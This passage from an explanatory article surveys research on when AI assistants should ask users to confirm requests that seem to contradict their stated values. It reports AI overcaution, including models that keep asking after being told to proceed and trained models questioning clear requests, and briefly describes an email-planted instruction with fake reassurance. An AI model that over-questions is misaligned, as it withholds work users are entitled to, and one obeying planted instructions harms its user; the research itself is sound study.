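Models also often fail to stop asking. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on conversations that began with an ambiguous request and a clarifying question. When simulated users then declined to clarify or told the model to go ahead, GPT-4.1 did so in only 41% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 14.5%, and both mostly asked again. Yet when users gave vague or unhelpful replies, many of the same models answered too soon, and the share of GPT-4.1's decisions that were correct fell from 78% on the first turn to 56% on the third.

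Luo and colleagues' benchmark includes users who contradict themselves, for example by saying that something is urgent and then that there is no rush. Few other tests of clarification involve a reversal. But the benchmark counts every contradiction as a reason to ask, so a model with a perfect score would question Dana about every box of eggs.

### Prompts that made models more cautious everywhere

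The easiest remedy is to tell the model when to ask. Dey and colleagues tried five versions: explaining the strategies and when to use them, supplying an accurate record of the user's preferences, asking the model to reason step by step about whether the preference still held, showing it examples, and generating five replies and keeping the best.

None of these methods worked reliably. The examples improved the choice of strategy by 4.7% when the user had revised a preference and worsened it by 3.4% when the preference was settled. Explanations and step-by-step reasoning had similar trade-offs. The models became more cautious in both situations, often by hedging, instead of learning when caution was useful. Generating five replies made almost no difference, probably because all five tended to follow the same strategy.

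A model can understand a general instruction to check with users, recognise a case that fits it, and still not ask. This is also a problem for OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules, insofar as they rely on a model to apply such an instruction.

To find out why, the researchers examined the internal activity of four smaller open models. A simple classifier used that activity to identify whether the user's preference was established, uncertain or revised, and was right 80.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Another predicted the strategy of the next reply 70% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the two signals were almost unrelated, and strengthening or removing the preference signal barely changed what the model wrote. The models apparently encoded the change in preference but didn't use it to choose a reply. The researchers couldn't rule out a connection somewhere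 else in the models.

They then trained the four models with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. The basic score was the average of three measures, namely whether the strategy was suitable, how good the reply was, and whether a simulated user accepted it. The improved version added a term for the model's internal activity near the start of its reply:

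reward = basic score − 0.1 × KL(strategies in the model ‖ strategies people chose)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the proportions of strategies that the classifier detects in the model match the percentages of people who chose each strategy in the same situation.

Before training, 48.0% of the four models' replies used a suitable strategy. Training with the basic score raised that to 55.5%, and adding the extra term raised it to 65.5%. A variant that also considered how the model would respond in a different situation reached 66.5%. The extra term also helped the models respond better to users unlike those in the training data. After training, these small models scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.7 without this training (63%), but lower than GPT-5.4 (73%).

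This is the most relevant training result for Dana, because it concerns preferences that really do change. It still leaves a third of replies with an unsuitable strategy, and its target is flawed. People chose to confirm revised preferences 24.6% of the time, and the extra term rewards a model for leaning towards confirmation to that degree whenever a preference has changed. It doesn't reward the model for confirming in the quarter of cases where most is at stake, so a model could match the target perfectly and still ask about the eggs as often as about the gift.

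### Spending a limited number of questions

Another approach is to decide whether to ask separately from writing the reply. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) have a system score each request by how much a clarifying answer would help, then allow questions only on a fixed share of requests, such as the top 10%. The developer, not the model, sets that share to suit the users.

Their method computes the score without training. The model writes a clarifying question and ten answers a user might give, and another program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If nearly all ten agree, the user's meaning is probably obvious and the question is unnecessary, but if they divide evenly, the question is worth asking. For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model's clarifying question was whether the user meant awards or nominations, and 80% of the generated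 answers said awards. The score is the entropy of the groups, which is 0.72 bits for an 80–20 split and 1 bit for an even one.

When GPT-3 answered factual questions, asking users about the 30% of requests that the new method ranked highest produced 49% of the improvement from asking about all of them. Choosing at random would have produced about 30%. A simpler method, which measured how much the model's own answers varied, did equally well in this test. The new method ranked requests best in four of six combinations of task and model, but even its best ranking scored only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

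Zhang and Choi tested models that are now very old on a mix of ambiguous and clear requests, none of which reversed a stated value, so the score wouldn't carry over to Dana unchanged. Ten simulated answers to "Do you still want to cancel?" might show what Dana would say, but an angry person's "yes" doesn't show whether she will regret cancelling. Entropy also ignores the stakes, which the value-of-information method of Dong and colleagues takes into account.

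The idea of a budget is more useful than the score. A developer could rank apparent changes by the expected benefit of asking, which on the original figures is 4.3 for the gift and -0.4 for the eggs. But Dana's requests arrive one at a time, so the assistant can't score them all before deciding which to ask about, as Zhang and Choi could with their test requests. If it uses its last question of the month on a train ticket, it has none left for the gift. It would be safer to use past requests to find a cut-off that keeps questions within the budget on average, and to allow an extra question when a request is unusually important.

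### Rewarding a model for asking

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to ask before answering. They removed facts needed for the answer from exam-style questions and kept a rubric listing what was missing. A medical question might omit the patient's age and history. A larger model played the user, revealed only what the small model asked for, and scored each turn.

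| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answered before the last turn | −2.0 |
| Asked about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asked about some of the list | 0.8 |
| Asked about the whole list | 1.0 |
| On the last turn, answered correctly | 1.0 |
| On the last turn, answered wrongly | −1.0 |
| On the last turn, was still asking | −2.0 |

Training raised the share of correct answers on questions of this kind from 33% to 62%, compared with 50% for GPT-4.1 and 57% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of answers the model gave after obtaining everything on the list rose from 21% to 68%.

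The trained model also began to question people whose requests were clear. On a separate set of tasks, the untrained model answered every clear request directly. After training on missing information, it did so for 62.5% of them, and a second version, trained on questions containing false claims, did so for 50%. The published shares are all multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight clear requests, and the exact figures mean little. Still, the rewards would lead one to expect a drop. Every training question had something wrong with it, and answering before the last turn always lost two points, so the model never learned that answering at once could be right.

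The version trained on false claims is closer to a change of values than the other, because the user sounds sure and the model has to object. After training, 89% of its answers came after it had corrected all the false claims, up from 19%. But it then asked at least one unnecessary question in 46% of conversations, up from under 1%. And a trainer can check whether a claim about physics is false, but nobody can look up whether Dana should still care about hens.

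Adding clear requests to the training data would help, but a fixed set of rewards would still not reflect the stakes. Suppose the model earned 1 for asking a needed question and lost 2 for failing to ask one, and also earned 1 for carrying out a clear request and lost 0.8 for questioning it. On the first choice alone, whether to ask or act, the model would score best by asking whenever the chance that a question was needed exceeded 37.5%. It would use the same threshold for the eggs and the gift.

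A developer could instead train the threshold into a model by using the losses in the threshold formula as penalties. The model would learn to ask at the right times only if the simulated users behaved like real ones, who confirm some of their own lapses and abandon some requests they meant. Simulating this behavior requires estimates of the catch and put-off rates, which are missing here as they are everywhere else.

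### Telling the model how busy the user is

A prompt can change how often a model asks questions, though it may not teach the model when to ask. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removed information from long agent tasks, such as which file to use or which limit to apply, and ran the agents to see which omissions made them fail. It then gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions included a note about how much the user minded interruptions. The gain in the table is the increase in the average share of intermediate goals the agent reached, compared with when it could not ask.

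| What the note said about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from being able to ask (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting beside the agent to answer its questions | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, and to be interrupted only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent asked the busy user fewer than half as many questions as the waiting one and still achieved about two thirds of the gain. With no note, it asked 62 more questions than it asked the busy user and gained another 6.6 points. With the waiting user, it asked 80 more than with no note but gained only another 2.3 points. So when the agent asked fewer questions, it seems to have dropped mostly the less useful ones. Whichever note it received, it also asked more often about omissions that made agents fail than about ones they could work around.

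This looks more encouraging than the prompts that Dey and colleagues tried, but the agent had an easier job, because a missing filename stops the work and an outdated preference doesn't. Pu and colleagues deliberately left out conflicting information, so they didn't test anything like Dana's case. They also left it to later work to fully weigh the benefits of asking against the interruptions.

A note such as "ask only about important things" would probably have different effects on different models. Without any note, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its runs on one set of tasks, and a model that judged its questions found needless clarification in 38% of the runs with questions. Gemini 3 Flash never asked anything on a set of programming tasks. A developer who keeps the same note but changes models may get an assistant that asks much more or much less often.

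Requiring a model to look for gaps before it starts has a stronger effect, but it also leads to more needless questions. Ning and colleagues added this step for two of the phone agents. With it, Claude Sonnet 5 obtained 85% of the details that only the owner knew, up from 26%, and completed 54% of tasks correctly, up from 39%. But only 42.5% of its requests for information were necessary and new, down from 60%. On those figures, needless requests rose from roughly one in every seven tasks to one per task. That may be acceptable if it stops a phone agent from booking the wrong flight, but an assistant that checks every purchase against a value profile would soon annoy its user.

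### Keeping the threshold outside the model

Since models can follow a strategy they receive but choose badly for themselves, a developer can have ordinary program code make the choice. The assistant would handle Dana's request in these steps:

1. The model compares the request with the value profile and copies out any line that the request contradicts.
2. It reports the evidence about a lapse, such as whether Dana mentioned the old value, gave a reason, or had just sent something angry.
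3. The program turns that evidence into a probability, using past cases.
4. It looks up the stakes from the action itself, including the amount of money, the deadline, and whether anyone can reverse it.
5. It compares the probability with the threshold for those stakes and selects one option: comply, comply with a notice, or ask.
6. The model writes the reply for that option and no other, and the program holds back an action that needs an answer until Dana gives one or the deadline arrives.

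This program takes the stakes into account, unlike the gate in Hossain and colleagues' memory system. It can also enforce rules that a model may fail to follow, such as asking only once.

This design has practical advantages over training. If Dana finds the questions annoying, the developer can give more weight to the burden of interrupting her, for her alone, without retraining anything. If the assistant asks a foolish question, the developer can check the log to see whether the fault lay in the model's interpretation of the message, the program's estimate of the stakes, or a threshold that was too low. The developer can also replace the model and keep the rule.

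Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that dividing up the work helps. Their ClarifyAgent uses separate steps to extract what the user has said, guess the type of user, record which details are known, missing or contradictory, and decide whether to ask. With Llama-3.1-8B, correct decisions rose from 71% to 88%. After a user had told it to go ahead, it did so 82% of the time, up from 44%. However, ClarifyAgent's language model still makes the final decision, and nobody seems to have tested the version with a numerical threshold on reversals of stated values.

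The first step, detecting that a request conflicts with the profile, is probably the weakest. If the model misses a conflict, the program can't apply its threshold. Suppose the model detects 80% of such conflicts and the catch rate is 40%. Even if the program asked about every conflict the model reported, the assistant would prevent only 32% of lapses. The phone agent that accepted the app's travel dates made this kind of error. For a few serious actions, the program can avoid the problem by requiring a fresh comparison with the profile for any payment or cancellation above £500, whether or not the model has reported a conflict.

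The probability still depends on the model's output. A model that gives too much weight to old statements may describe an ordinary message as impulsive, and a precise threshold can't correct that. A stranger who plants "cancel the gift" in an email can also lower the estimated chance of a lapse by adding "I've thought about this carefully", so the program should take reassurances only from messages that Dana herself typed. An amount or a deadline taken from the payment record is harder to fake.

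The model may also fail to carry out the decision. Dey and colleagues found that the model followed the supplied strategy on 95% of turns, but they measured this in everyday conversations about preferences, not after ten rounds in which the model had argued for the opposite course. Claude Sonnet 4.6 might keep questioning the executive about Alex even if a program had told it to comply. For the gift, the program can avoid this by sending the cancellation itself once the decision is made. A letter needs a separate check that it says what Dana asked for, because a program that checks only whether a letter exists would have passed all 71 of the altered letters in Yang's study.

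## Checking the threshold against real use

Once the assistant is in use, its developer needs to know whether it asks too often or too rarely. The developer can't tell from the logs alone, because nobody has labelled which apparent changes of values were real and which were lapses. A user who confirms a change may mean it, may be agreeing automatically, or may still be in the lapse. A user who withdraws one may have recognized a lapse or given up on a real change. Hossain and colleagues could report a precision of 79% for their memory system because a program had labelled every event in their test conversations.

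### An audit with the lapses labelled

An invented example shows how much information is missing from the logs. Suppose 1,000 requests contradict users' value profiles, of which 100 are lapses and 900 are genuine updates. A detector flags 70 of the lapses and 90 of the updates, and the assistant asks users to confirm all 160. The catch rate is 0.4 and the put-off rate is 0.1.

| | Withdrew the request | Confirmed it |
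|---|---|---|
| 70 lapses | 28 | 42 |
| 90 genuine updates | 9 | 81 |
| What the developer sees | 37 | 123 |

The assistant's questions stop 28 lapses, about one for every six questions it asks, but they also deter 9 people who meant what they said. The assistant never asks about the other 30 lapses.

The developer sees only the bottom row. About a third of the people who confirmed had lapsed, and about a quarter of those who withdrew their request had meant it.

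A stricter detector might flag only 50 of those 70 lapses and 18 of those 90 genuine updates. The assistant would then ask only 3.4 questions for each lapse it stops. Whether that is better depends on the stakes. The last two columns below show the net benefit compared with never asking, first if every request were like the eggs and then if every request were like the gift. They use the earlier losses of 0.5 for each question, 2 for either mistake with the eggs, and 50 for a lapse or 20 for a blocked update with the gift.

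| Detector | Questions | Lapses stopped | People deterred | Benefit for eggs | Benefit for gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 160 | 28 | 9 | −42 | 1,140 |
| Stricter | 68 | 20 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 930 |

The original detector does more harm than good for eggs, while the stricter one does about as much good as harm. For gifts, the original is better because it stops eight more lapses. The difference comes from the 92 questions that only the original detector triggers. Lapses make up 22% of those, which is above the 11% threshold for asking about the gift but far below the 70% threshold for the eggs. A developer should therefore use the stricter detector for groceries and the original one for large, irreversible payments.

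### Counting questions, withdrawals and reversals

The easiest figure to collect is the number of questions per hundred conversations. It measures the burden on users, but not whether the questions were worth asking. It is more useful when the developer breaks it down by the amount at stake, because four per hundred might be reasonable for payments but far too many for groceries.

The share of requests that people withdraw is hard to interpret by itself, but changes in it over time are informative. In the experiment by Katsaros and colleagues, Twitter users became more likely to send their reply unchanged with each further prompt, and not only because the most determined users received the most prompts. If an assistant's users also withdrew fewer requests over time, that would suggest habituation. But they may also have started to think before making such requests, so that more of the remaining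 ones are genuine.

Later reversals provide some evidence about lapses. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that hospitals already use reversals to find mistakes that nobody reported. A program searches the records for orders that a clinician cancels and soon replaces with a slightly different one, such as the same drug at another dose. In one large health system, clinicians placed 21.4 million orders in a year and cancelled 1.8% of them within 30 minutes.

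A quick reversal doesn't always indicate a mistake, so researchers phone the clinician within six hours. They ask open questions about what happened, without suggesting that anything went wrong. In a preliminary analysis of orders whose frequency had changed, 130 of 151 reversals reflected errors. False alarms in these measures often occur because a new test result came in or both orders were acceptable.

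An assistant's developer could look for two patterns. If Dana orders the cheapest eggs and switches to free-range an hour later, the assistant may have acted on a lapse. If she withdraws a request after the assistant asks her to confirm it, then makes it again two days later, the question may have discouraged her from something she really wanted. The developer could then ask a few of these users why they changed their minds, since Dana may have switched only because free-range eggs were on offer.

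The developer also has to set a time limit for counting reversals. For orders with a changed frequency, extending the limit for cancelling from 5 to 30 minutes more than doubled the number of reversals found, while the share that were errors fell only from 88% to 86%. Dana's temper may last until morning, so an assistant needs a longer limit, although this will also include a larger number of ordinary changes of mind.

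Counting reversals misses mistakes that nobody notices and mistakes that can't be undone. Spector and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss errors that reach the patient. Dana can't recover the matching funds for her gift after midnight, so she may do nothing even if she bitterly regrets cancelling. A low rate of reversals is therefore least reassuring for the decisions with the highest stakes.

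### Asking people a few days later

The developer can also ask users directly: "Last Tuesday you told me to cancel your gift to the sanctuary, and I did. Are you glad it turned out that way?" The developer should put this question to people who confirmed, people who withdrew, and people who were never asked to confirm. Of these measures, only this one collects the user's considered view, which the definition of a lapse depends on. But even a calm answer a week later isn't neutral, because people tend to find reasons for whatever happened.

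In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of email now appeared to support it. When the researchers asked participants to explain their ratings, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said minutes before. Even when people had chosen an extreme rating, they missed about a third of the reversals.

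Dana would probably remember cancelling a £5,000 gift better than she would remember a rating on a clipboard. But if the assistant had talked her into keeping the gift, she might sincerely explain a week later why that had been right all along.

Making a choice may also change what people want. In many experiments, people rate an option higher after choosing it and lower after rejecting it. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, warn that much of this evidence has a serious flaw, which Chen and Risen had pointed out. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice reveals which option the person already preferred, so later ratings can move apart even if choosing changed nothing. It is therefore uncertain how much choosing changes preferences.

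The timing of the follow-up could matter too. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes two older experiments with conflicting results. In one, people's ratings of books shifted after they chose and stayed shifted for half an hour. In the other, 4 minutes after choosing a job, people leaned towards the one they had rejected. After 15 minutes they leaned towards the one they had chosen, and after 90 the shift had disappeared. Waiting a few days seems safer than asking within the hour, although neither experiment lasted that long.

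Asking people how confident they feel is a poor substitute. In Yang's investment experiment, average confidence in the decision was between 69 and 76 out of 100 in all six groups, with no detectable difference between them, but the share who sent the cancellation they had asked for ranged from 12% to 88%.

Follow-ups also take up users' attention, and people who found the question annoying may ignore them. Spector and colleagues wait three months before contacting clinicians again after an interview or a refusal, and an assistant could do the same.

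### Withholding the question at random

Some people change their minds unprompted, so the developer needs a comparison group to measure the effect of asking. The assistant would flag requests as usual, but for a random half of users it would comply without asking.

Suppose the developer does this with 320 flagged requests like those in the audit, and everyone answers the follow-up accurately.

| Answer to the follow-up | Asked (160) | Not asked (160) |
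|---|---|---|
| Regrets that the assistant carried out the request | 42 | 70 |
| Regrets withdrawing the request | 9 | 0 |

Comparing the two groups gives the catch rate and the put-off rate, the two figures that couldn't be calculated from the logs. Judging by the group that received no question, about 70 of every 160 flagged requests are lapses. Questions reduced the number of regretted lapses from 70 to 42, so the catch rate is 1 − 42/70, or 0.4. The other 90 requests were genuine, and 9 people regret dropping theirs, so the put-off rate is 9/90, or 0.1.

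With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from roughly 18% to 56%, so a developer couldn't measure the rate for Dana alone and would have to combine results from many users.

Biased answers would distort the two rates differently. Suppose a third of the people with regrets say they are glad, whichever group they are in. The estimated catch rate would still be 0.4, because both numbers in the fraction would shrink by a third. But the estimated put-off rate would fall to about 0.05, half its real value, and the developer would underestimate the harm questions do. The estimated catch rate could also be too high if people who confirmed a request defend it more strongly than people who were never asked.

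Randomising users is better than randomising individual requests, because a question can affect what someone does later. In the Twitter experiment, people in the prompted half sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than people who never saw a prompt. Part of that drop came from replies they never started writing, which would not appear in a record of button presses.

Withholding a question about £5,000 might seem irresponsible if the developer expects asking to help, so the developer can restrict the experiment to requests near the threshold, where the expected benefit of asking is small either way. Those requests are also the most useful for deciding whether to move the threshold.

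The follow-up should include some requests that the detector didn't flag. In the audit, 30 of the 840 unflagged requests were lapses, so following up 200 of them would reveal about seven. Otherwise the developer could improve the questions without learning how many lapses the detector misses.

### Missed and needless questions in a real system

*CLARA* (Shukla, Tib and Garg, 2026) illustrates the choice in a setting where the right answers are known. It describes a program that searches cancer data to answer questions such as how common a mutation is in lung cancer. The answer can depend on details the user left out, such as whether to count every mutation that alters a protein or only those that cut it short. The program calculates the answer both ways and asks the user only if the results differ by more than a set amount.

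The researchers tested CLARA and several alternatives on 120 questions. For half of them, the missing detail changed the answer enough to matter.

| Method | Missed questions (of 60) | Needless questions (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| CLARA | 0 | 13 |
| Machine-learning classifier in place of CLARA's mixed method | 1 | 2 |
| Fixed language rules only | 0 | 31 |
| Always ask | 0 | 60 |
| Never ask | 60 | 0 |

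The classifier was right 97.5% of the time, compared with 89.2% for CLARA. But accuracy counts missed questions and needless ones equally, and they may not be equally bad. CLARA missed one fewer question than the classifier but asked 11 more needless ones, so it is the better choice if giving a researcher the wrong figure is more than 11 times as bad as an unnecessary interruption. That is probably true for a published result, but it might not be for casual exploration.

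That ratio depends on how often a question is needed. If the missing detail mattered in only 10% of queries, and both methods kept the same error rates, CLARA would ask 99 more needless questions for each miss it avoided. A difference of one miss could also easily be due to chance, so a developer would want a much larger test before relying on either ratio.

CLARA's developers could run both calculations and see whether the difference mattered, but nobody can run Dana's week twice, once with the gift and once without. The developers could also assume that users would answer questions correctly, which Dana's assistant can't do.

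### Asking one person less often

Some people rarely lapse, and others don't mind questions, so a single threshold won't suit everyone. The obvious way to adapt is to ask people less often if they nearly always confirm. *Hedwig*, a programming assistant by Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026), partly works this way. It uses a developer's approvals and refusals to learn when to check in before changing code, and it checks in less often once the developer has approved at least 90% of its proposals.

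So far, only simulated developers have tested Hedwig. After learning from a cautious one, it checked in before 6 of 11 changes, including all 4 that an AI judge rated as needing a check-in. After learning from a permissive one, it still checked in before 4 changes, although the judge rated none as needing a check-in.

This approach is limited because approval can mean several things. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they receive from AI agents, then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another stopped reading them under pressure to deliver work within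 hours.

The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not apply to other users. The interviews are still good evidence that people can approve prompts because they are tired or facing a deadline, not just because they trust the system. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval alone shouldn't count as evidence that someone wants the system to decide for them. The high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts may also reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust.

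An unbroken run of approvals may even be a sign of fatigue. Suppose Dana reads every question, only 5% of the requests she is asked about are lapses, and the catch and put-off rates are 0.4 and 0.1. She would confirm 88.5% of the time, so the chance of 20 confirmations in a row is about 9%. If she taps "yes" automatically, the chance is close to 100%, so the run is about 11 times as likely if she isn't paying attention. A lower put-off rate would make this ratio smaller, but the assistant still couldn't treat the run as proof of trust.

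The assistant has better reasons to ask Dana less if she says she wants fewer questions, or if her follow-up answers show that she stands by what she confirmed. If she always confirms that she wants cheap groceries and never reverses that choice, the assistant can stop asking about groceries, but it hasn't learned whether it can stop asking about donations. It should still send her an occasional follow-up, because otherwise it would get no answers that could show it was wrong to stop asking.

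If the assistant suspects fatigue, it should also ask less, in this case to preserve Dana's attention. It should drop the low-stakes questions and trust her next "yes" less.

Dana should also be able to set the rate herself. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% refused blanket permission and wanted a separate request each time. Such a person might approve nearly every request and still value being asked, but a system that learned from approvals would gradually stop asking. Preferences also vary by context, since 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. An assistant that asks once a month would need more than a year and a half to collect 20 answers, whereas Dana could change a setting in seconds.

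Many proposed systems don't offer that control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 designs for giving AI agents permissions and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke their choices later. Two others updated their rules from users' decisions but gave users no way to prevent or reverse the updates. Hedwig does better because a developer can see what it has learned and withdraw its freedom in one area without erasing the rest.

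For Dana, the control could be a slider from "ask rarely" to "ask often", with an example of its effect, such as "At this setting, I would have asked you twice last month instead of seven times." Moving the slider towards "ask rarely" would raise the burden the assistant assigns to a question, so it would stop asking about the eggs before it stopped asking about the gift.

### Signs of a bad threshold

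A developer can use these measures together to find out what has gone wrong. Moving the threshold is only sometimes the remedy.

| Sign | Likely problem | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone confirms and is later glad | Threshold too low | Raise it for that kind of request, or use a notice |
| Nearly everyone confirms, but many later regret it | Question doesn't catch lapses | Change its timing or appearance, or offer undo |
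| People withdraw requests and soon make them again | Question puts people off | Make the wording more neutral, then raise the threshold if that fails |
| People often regret requests the assistant never asked about | Threshold too high, or detector misses conflicts | Check whether the detector flagged them, then lower the threshold or fix the detector |
| The same users withdraw less with each question | Habituation, or fewer lapses | Compare follow-up answers, and drop low-stakes questions if regret hasn't fallen |
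| Most questions concern small purchases | Rule ignores the stakes | Set separate thresholds by amount and reversibility |
| Many users turn questions off | Burden set too low | Ask less by default and let users choose the rate |

The first two problems look identical in the logs but need nearly opposite corrections. A developer who saw only a 95% confirmation rate might raise the threshold in both cases. In the second case, that would remove a question that wasn't working, but people would be just as likely to regret what they had done.

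If most questions turn out to be unnecessary, a visible reminder may be enough, and it doesn't interrupt anyone. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined 2.6 million hospital orders and found significantly fewer orders for the wrong patient when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so other differences may explain part of the result. For Dana, the equivalent would be a small "caged hens" label beside the eggs in her basket, which she can act on or ignore.
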